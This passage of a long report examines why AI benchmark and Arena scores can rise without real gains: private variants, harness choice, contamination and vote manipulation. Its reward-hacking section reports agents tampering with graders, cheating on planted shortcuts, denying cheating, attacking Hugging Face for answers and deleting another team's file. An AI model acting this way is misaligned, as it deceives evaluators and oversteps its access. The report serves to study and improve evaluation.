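Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because its prompts are fixed and a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the data would double a model's wins among real voters. But ArenaHard results usually match Arena's ranking closely, and an increase of 26 percentage points on 500 prompts is far too large to be due to chance.

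The MMLU scores are weaker evidence that the gain was not a real improvement. Training on real conversations could make a model better at understanding requests and explaining its answers, and a multiple-choice test would barely measure either skill. A better check would be to have people judge the three versions on tasks from outside Arena, such as questions from a company's customers.

### When old models stop competing

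Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 models as retired. It had retired about 88% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Arena retired a model with strong Russian in 2023, the model's score would be based mostly on English prompts, and it would get no credit for its Russian as prompts in other languages became more common. This could also distort the scores of the models that had beaten it or lost to it.

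The researchers showed this with four simulated models and two types of task. The ranking reflected the models' results on both types when all four stayed to the end, but the order changed when one left halfway through, just before the second type became more common.

In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often. This reduces the imbalance between popular and neglected models, but it can't show how a retired model would have handled newer prompts.

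### How few votes can change first place

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which one ranks first. Jenny Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM found in 2025 that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model. Both models were versions of GPT-4, so the practical difference was tiny.

Dishonest votes are a more serious risk. If a model has won half of 3,000 battles, 100 fake wins raise its share to 51.6%, which adds about 11 points to its rating. In another 2025 study, Rui Min and colleagues simulated such attacks on past data and found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. The attacker doesn't have to wait for that model to appear in a battle, because votes on its competitors also change the ranking.

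To cheat in favour of a particular model, an attacker has to recognise it from its answers. Arena discards conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's name. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These measures make the attack harder, but outsiders can't tell how many well-disguised votes are still counted.

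### The rules in 2026

Arena has tightened its rules since the Llama 4 episode. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The model must become public within two weeks of the score and stay available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

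Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately and withdraw any of them. If they later release one, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. LMArena's 2025 policy used a similar label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and required 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but no longer specifies the number of votes.

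Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, which Arena has adopted only in part:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer sees them, unless it releases the model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
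| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the visitor's question. A developer could use it to ask for the friendly tone or neat layout that voters like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the newer policy, no longer mentions this option.

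Arena also keeps changing how it collects and counts votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both effects before adding the votes to the rankings in May.

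In June, Arena launched a ranking of agents that relies on users' votes and also on their behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask the model to try again. On 12 October it changed how it measures errors in command-line work, and many models moved up or down on that measure. Arena explained the change publicly, but such decisions still give the company influence over the results, even though it doesn't cast the votes.

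### Who pays Arena

Arena's main product is AI Evaluations, a service LMArena launched on 16 September 2025. Customers pay for detailed reports on how their models perform with Arena's visitors, and receive samples of the feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, or about $8 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they ordered fewer tests.

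Investors have valued the company accordingly. In January 2026 it was worth $1.7 billion, and in October $3.1 billion. The company's announcements and press reports name these investors:

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investors | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | a16z, UC Investments | Lightspeed, Laude Ventures, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins, The House Fund |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments | a16z, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Laude Ventures |
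| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital, Endeavor Catalyst, a16z, Felicis, AMP PBC, QuantumLight, The House Fund |

The May 2025 list comes from an LMArena press release (2025), and the January list from LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. The October list comes from the investment news site HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). None of the three lists includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

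The official lists of Arena's investors don't include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, so the money that some reports mention from these companies was more likely payment for evaluations. The description of TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast episode with Arena's founders, calls the companies that Arena ranks its "backers" and mentions money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An online summary of the episode with the same title (2026) lists these three and Meta as investors.

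However, Arena is indirectly linked to AI developers through its investors. Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Both would profit if the developer they backed did well on the leaderboard, but they would also lose money on Arena if the public stopped trusting it.

Arena says that it sells evaluations to AI developers, but it doesn't publish a list of its customers. Its investor Felicis wrote that "the world's leading model developers" use the service. The primary sources therefore show that Arena takes money from developers of the kind it ranks, but not which ones pay or how much.

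The founders argue that this doesn't affect the ranking. They say developers can't pay to appear on the public leaderboard, move up or have a bad score removed. The public casts the votes, and anyone can inspect the program that calculates the scores. LMArena promised in *AI Evaluations*, its announcement of the paid service, to apply the same method to all models, whether or not their developers are customers. The company also has a strong commercial reason to keep that promise. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) describes Arena's independence from developers as the basis of its business, and few people would pay for its reports if they believed its ranks were for sale. Arena said when it announced the October investment that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

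These are good reasons to doubt that Arena sells places on the leaderboard, and there is no public evidence that it does. But outsiders can only partly check the ranking, because Arena releases just a fraction of its data. A developer can also gain from the paid service without cheating. If a report shows that voters prefer a competitor's shorter answers to legal questions, the developer can train its next model to write shorter ones, and that model may rank higher.

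This is part of what customers are buying. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that it competes "for the same dollar" as sellers of training data such as Mercor and Scale AI. If Arena stated next to each score whether the developer is a customer and how many private variants it tested, readers could see whether customers' models climb the public ranking faster than they improve on tests that Arena doesn't run.

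## How else can a score rise without a matching gain in ability?

Developers can raise a score by choosing the best of many private variants, as they can on Arena. They can also improve the harness, train models on tasks that resemble the test, or train them on the test itself, sometimes by accident. Some models pass without doing the task. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

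### A better harness or a luckier run

A developer can often raise a model's score by giving it better instructions, more tools or more time, without changing the model. This is ordinary engineering, and customers benefit if they get the same setup. But a comparison is misleading when a developer tests its own model in a carefully tuned setup and a competitor's model in a poor one.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with the standard harness from Scale AI's leaderboard and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports these figures and notes that such differences are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress. But the two runs may have differed in other ways too.

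Dan and colleagues ran three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on all 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, using each of three harnesses. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files, and had no time limit on commands. The harness mainly changed how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) the models used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million in one harness and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three.

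A better harness may have had little room to raise the score on the repaired tasks, since even the weakest system in the main comparison solved 87.2% of them. SWE-bench Verified, where the effect was 15 points, is an older benchmark that had more room for improvement.

Harnesses also have characteristic weaknesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Both models tended to fail through bad reasoning in one harness, poor checking or too many steps in another, and idling until time ran out in the third. Testing every model in the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because that harness's weaknesses may hurt some models more than others. Running each model in several harnesses shows how much the choice of harness affects its score.

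Changes to an evaluator's software can also raise scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better when retested after Epoch AI upgraded its version of the benchmark. One widely used grading package had a bug, which researchers found in 2025, that made it give the official solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, a score of only about 70%. Anyone who compared a new model's score with one from before the bug was fixed could have mistaken the effect of the fix for progress.

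Computing resources are easier to standardise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the method from Anthropic's study of hardware effects. It ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the results.

A developer can also run a benchmark several times and publish the best result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above the average (1.54 × 1.5), enough to look like a small improvement.

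Publishing every run would expose this kind of selection. The leaderboard for DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve, comes close to doing this. It reports each model's average over four runs of the full set and, separately, the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

### The coding tables of September 2026

Four developers launched models in the first days of September 2026 and published their DeepSWE scores: 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't form a single leaderboard because, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, the developers tested their models under different conditions, which they only partly disclosed.

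The top three scores would be too close to rank even if the conditions had been identical. With 113 tasks, a score of 74% from one run has a standard error of about 4 points, and the three scores are within 1.7 points of each other.

The tables also mixed new results with borrowed ones. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeated a whole row of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench figures, and its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's system card. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But the new model may get the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, while its competitors' scores come from older or less carefully tuned runs.

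Published scores for the same model can differ widely:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic's and Meta's tables both put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. A reader who took Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 and Meta's for Sol would conclude that Sol was ahead by almost 20 points. Marie suggests that the benchmark version, tools, budget, scoring or harness differed, but the tables don't show which of these caused the gap.

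### Several models against one

A harness can call more than one model. It may send a problem to several models, or several copies of one model, and ask another to choose or combine the answers. Suppose three models each solve 70% of the problems in a benchmark and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would get

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or 78.4%, assuming there are only two possible answers. If a program could recognise any correct answer, the system would get 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Real gains are smaller because models often fail on the same problems, and three models that always made the same mistakes would gain nothing.

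A customer who can buy the whole system gets these extra correct answers. But a leaderboard that lists the system beside a single model compares three or more answers with one. Reporting the number of model calls and tokens per task would show the difference. Vats and Golev recommend reporting token use, waiting time and the full harness, and comparing success rates within a fixed budget. A fair test of a three-model system would also let the single model try three times and choose among its own answers.

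### Practice on imitations of the test

Developers can write thousands of tasks in the style of a benchmark and train a model on them. They can also teach it the expected answer format or what a grader tends to reward. People in the field call this "benchmaxxing". The training data contains no test items, so searching it for copied questions finds nothing.

A better check is to change the test slightly. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this with MaxxBench. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, changed what each one asks for or the code it starts from, and adapted the official solutions and hidden tests to fit. A change may be as small as requiring file names in lowercase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study by researchers at GAIR and Xinxu AI, repeated the comparison with two Chinese models in one harness:

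| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, so the models can't have learned the fixes from the projects' histories. Practice on similar tasks could explain the drops. The modified tasks may also be harder, and the study doesn't report how a model with no special preparation would do on both versions.

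Larger changes make the cause even harder to identify. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a new version of a benchmark in which experienced programmers set the criteria for whether a project should accept a model's code. Models with similar scores on the old version did very differently on the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
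| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Its developer may have tuned it more closely to tasks like the old ones. But Cognition deliberately made the new version of the benchmark harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. A harder test can separate models that an easier one couldn't, even if no developer tuned a model for either.

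### Test items in the training data

Contamination can be unintentional. Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, where people post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions. A model that was trained on a question may reproduce the answer from memory instead of working it out, as OpenAI found models doing with fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers have long looked for contamination by writing new questions similar to those in an existing test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems designed to match the GSM8K test in style and difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored about the same on both.

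LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, keeps adding problems from programming competitions and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. A sudden drop in score at that date suggests that the model had memorised earlier problems, although the newer ones may also be harder. The method depends on developers giving accurate dates for their training data, and the same problems may not work for later models, whose training data could include them.

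Rewording questions tests how much a model depends on familiar text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for text matching 513 MMLU questions and judged 13.8% of them to be contaminated. It then reworded 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly. Six models' scores fell by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Indirect wording can make a question harder to understand, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. The paper also tested whether models could guess or reconstruct hidden parts of the questions, and this method flagged 72.5% on average. The two estimates for the same questions differ so much that a contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it.

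Training new models on purpose-built data shows cause and effect more clearly. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training data of small models. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems the models solved, but about 100 copies raised that share close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them.

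These models had at most 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and could solve almost no MATH problems without leaks. A larger model that understands some mathematics might learn more from the same solutions. The experiment also suggests testing for memorisation by raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

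In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported direct evidence of leaked test questions in recent base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced one programming problem from HumanEval, including the original misspelling "examble".

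The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent's Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

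ERNIE fell from first place to last. The lower score is too harsh in one respect, because the model could probably have solved some leaked items without having seen them. But the method also misses leaks, which inflates the score. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which poses largely the same problems with more thorough tests. The method counted a match only when the model reproduced the reference solution word for word, and many reference solutions differ between the two versions, even though memorising HumanEval still helps a model on HumanEval+.

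Leaks can also involve the tests that grade an agent's work. R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules found only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, while its predecessor's never did. The GAIR researchers repeated the check and found such rules in the new model's output on 9 of 63 tasks and in the old model's on 1. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the new model included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

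A model could guess vocal ranges from music textbooks, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. R40 Research also edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule, which is much harder to explain as a guess.

Developers can search their own training data for test questions, which outsiders usually can't do. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small models for robots and other devices, describes two searches. One looks for shared sequences of five words and gives rare sequences more weight. The other compares the meaning of training examples and test questions, so it can find paraphrases. When the developers removed the matching test questions, scores on most benchmarks changed little. Publishing this result is useful, but readers have to trust the developers' search.

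### Passing without doing the task

A model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It might look up the solution, tamper with the scoring program or write code that produces only the outputs needed to pass the tests. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training rewards a shortcut as much as a real solution if both earn the same score.

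*BAITBENCH* (2026) shows how much cheating can inflate a result. It gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, then compared each agent's results on public and held-out data. Another model judged whether the agent had cheated. Among runs measured by accuracy, the median gap between public and held-out accuracy was 25 percentage points in the 135 runs where the judge found cheating and half a point in the other 689.

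The harness wasn't a significant cause of the cheating. When the researchers moved two models from their developers' harnesses to a common one, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67%. Changes of this size could be due to chance.

Shortcuts are common in official evaluations too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI used a language model to search records of the models' actions, and staff reviewed records by hand to make sure cheating hadn't inflated its published results. NIST also had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its automated search found, but warned that the search could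 miss others.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. The checking takes time. AISI says cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

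In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to find answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

In December the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results:

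| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The range is too wide for luck to explain, but the figures don't show how much cheating raised any model's score on other benchmarks. Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts that have little to do with tests, such as when an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check its judgements or how natural the scenarios are.

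Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7% on DeepSWE in September. Its cheating rate is a reason to inspect the records of its DeepSWE runs, but it isn't evidence that the model cheated in them. DeepSWE blocks internet access and uses hand-written tests of a program's behaviour, which removes some of the easiest shortcuts.

### When practice is real learning

Preparing for a good test can also teach the ability it measures. A student who works through hundreds of past papers usually learns some mathematics, and a model may too. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their small models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. In 14 of 17 cases, this made them better at predicting the solutions to new problems with changed numbers. The gain can't have come from memorised test answers, although better prediction isn't the same as solving the problems.

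Benchmark tasks can make good training exercises because software can check the work. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks in which a model can run a program but not read its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto considers such tasks valuable for training because their many small checks reward partial progress. It also argues that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

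Developers say they check gains on private tests, so they would notice if a model had improved only on the public ones. They have good reason to, since customers will soon find out if a model is useless outside a benchmark. But outsiders can't verify a result on a test they can't see. A private test may also share the style of the practice tasks, especially if the same team wrote both.

Each explanation requires different evidence. If a model reproduces a test item that nobody showed it, the item has almost certainly leaked. A record of the model's actions can reveal cheating. To find out whether practice taught a general skill, evaluators need to test the model before and after practice, on both the public benchmark and new tasks.

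As with the practice tasks that data companies sell, similar gains on the benchmark and the new tasks suggest real learning, while a gain mainly on the benchmark suggests familiarity with its style. Comparing gains avoids the main weakness of MaxxBench and FrontierCode 2.0, because it doesn't matter much if the new tasks are somewhat harder. Both sets of tasks should use the same harness, budget and number of attempts.

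The comparison needs many tasks because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 tasks in each set and scores near 80%, the difference between the two gains would have to be about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 89 tasks in each, it would have to be about 17 points. Both thresholds apply if the four scores are independent, and would be lower if the model tended to solve the same tasks before and after the practice.

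## Do higher scores go with more useful work?

A developer can teach its model a real skill, and raise its score, without making the model more useful to customers. Whether a higher score means better work depends on the test's construct validity, or whether it measures what its makers claim. Psychologists developed this idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence for it, which lead to three questions that researchers can test:

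- Coverage: do the items include all the important parts of the ability?
- Agreement: do models that do well on the test also do well on other measures of the same ability?
- Prediction: do the scores predict how well models perform outside the test?

AIME, the mathematics competition that developers quote most often, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with larger numbers.

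### How often benchmark builders check

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. A team of 29 specialists then read the 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each paper, one specialist answered a fixed set of questions:

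| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

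About 65% of the papers made no comparison that could show agreement, and 69% made no comparison with a more realistic setting. Almost half of the definitions were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness".

Two specialists independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes-or-no question means giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. The large differences in the table are therefore credible, but differences of a few points are not. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which developers often feature in their announcements.

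### Testing SWE-bench Verified against real reviewers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, illustrates how the three questions apply. Epoch AI considers the set-up realistic because a model receives what a project's maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes to accept) would see.

However, the benchmark covers a narrow range of work. Its tasks come from just 12 projects, and in a sample of 95 tasks, the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. The hidden tests don't check whether code is readable or follows the project's style, and some reject good fixes.

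To compare test results with human judgment, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 original human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

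Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem at all.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes. With only 47 of those fixes, the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that it was growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5.

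The two ways of grading agreed better on the order of the models. Each newer Anthropic model did at least slightly better than the last with the maintainers, as it had on the tests. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests almost equally often, with 61 and 60 patches, and METR found GPT-5's code to be of substantially lower quality.

METR's earlier work also suggests that SWE-bench Verified predicted usefulness poorly. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, although the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's tasks. A model that solves half of the tasks alone may still slow a programmer down if its mistakes are hard to find and correct.

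The patch review may understate what models can do with feedback, because each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

### Why rankings can hold when scores don't

If a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers can use it to find better methods even when its percentages mean little. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He accepts the common criticisms of benchmarks, but thinks critics overlook why benchmarks have still driven progress.

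Researchers put test items online and competed on them for years, although in theory they should have kept the items locked away. Models that are repeatedly adjusted to do well on the same items may come to fit the peculiarities of those items. Hardt therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He attributes the success of benchmarks to rankings carrying over from one dataset to another much better than scores do.

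The main historical evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat other methods on it by a wide margin, which started a boom in AI research. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 photographs. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new test, but the order barely changed:

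| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each 10-point gain on the original test came with a gain of about 11 points on the new one. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old photographs, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, scores were almost the same as on the original test.

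Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

### Whether language models keep their order

Unlike those image models, language models are trained on data that each developer chooses for itself, so a weaker model may have had more training for a particular test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed correcting for this by training all models on the same relevant examples before comparing them.

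Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, the share in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was barely higher, at 0.55. When every model was given the same training, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs, and τ for mathematics rose to 0.84. The stable rankings of the ImageNet era therefore carry over only partly to language models, unless the models have had the same training.

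The ranking after equal preparation is the better guide for a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, while the ranking as released is more useful to a company that will use the model as it comes, because the developer's preparation is part of what it gets. All 61 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and anyone could download them. Outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way.

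Many benchmarks have no suitable training examples, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used two rounds of training instead. In the first, the model trains on one solved example. In the second, it answers each test question several times and is rewarded for matching its most common answer, so this round doesn't use the answer key.

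They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and to versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, those versions had scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but the gap almost vanished after the two rounds of training. A version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 still scored higher than the original.

Wang and Heckel attribute most of the vanished lead to familiarity with the task. The original model may also have learned some of the same mathematics in both rounds, in which case the earlier gains were real but easy to reproduce. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of a benchmark did almost as well on the other half.

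### From test items to paid projects

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, so it addresses more directly whether scores predict useful work. To build it, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from other sources (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The final 240 projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements and product designs. They had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200.

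An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of accepted projects is called the automation rate. The best published results have risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
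| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

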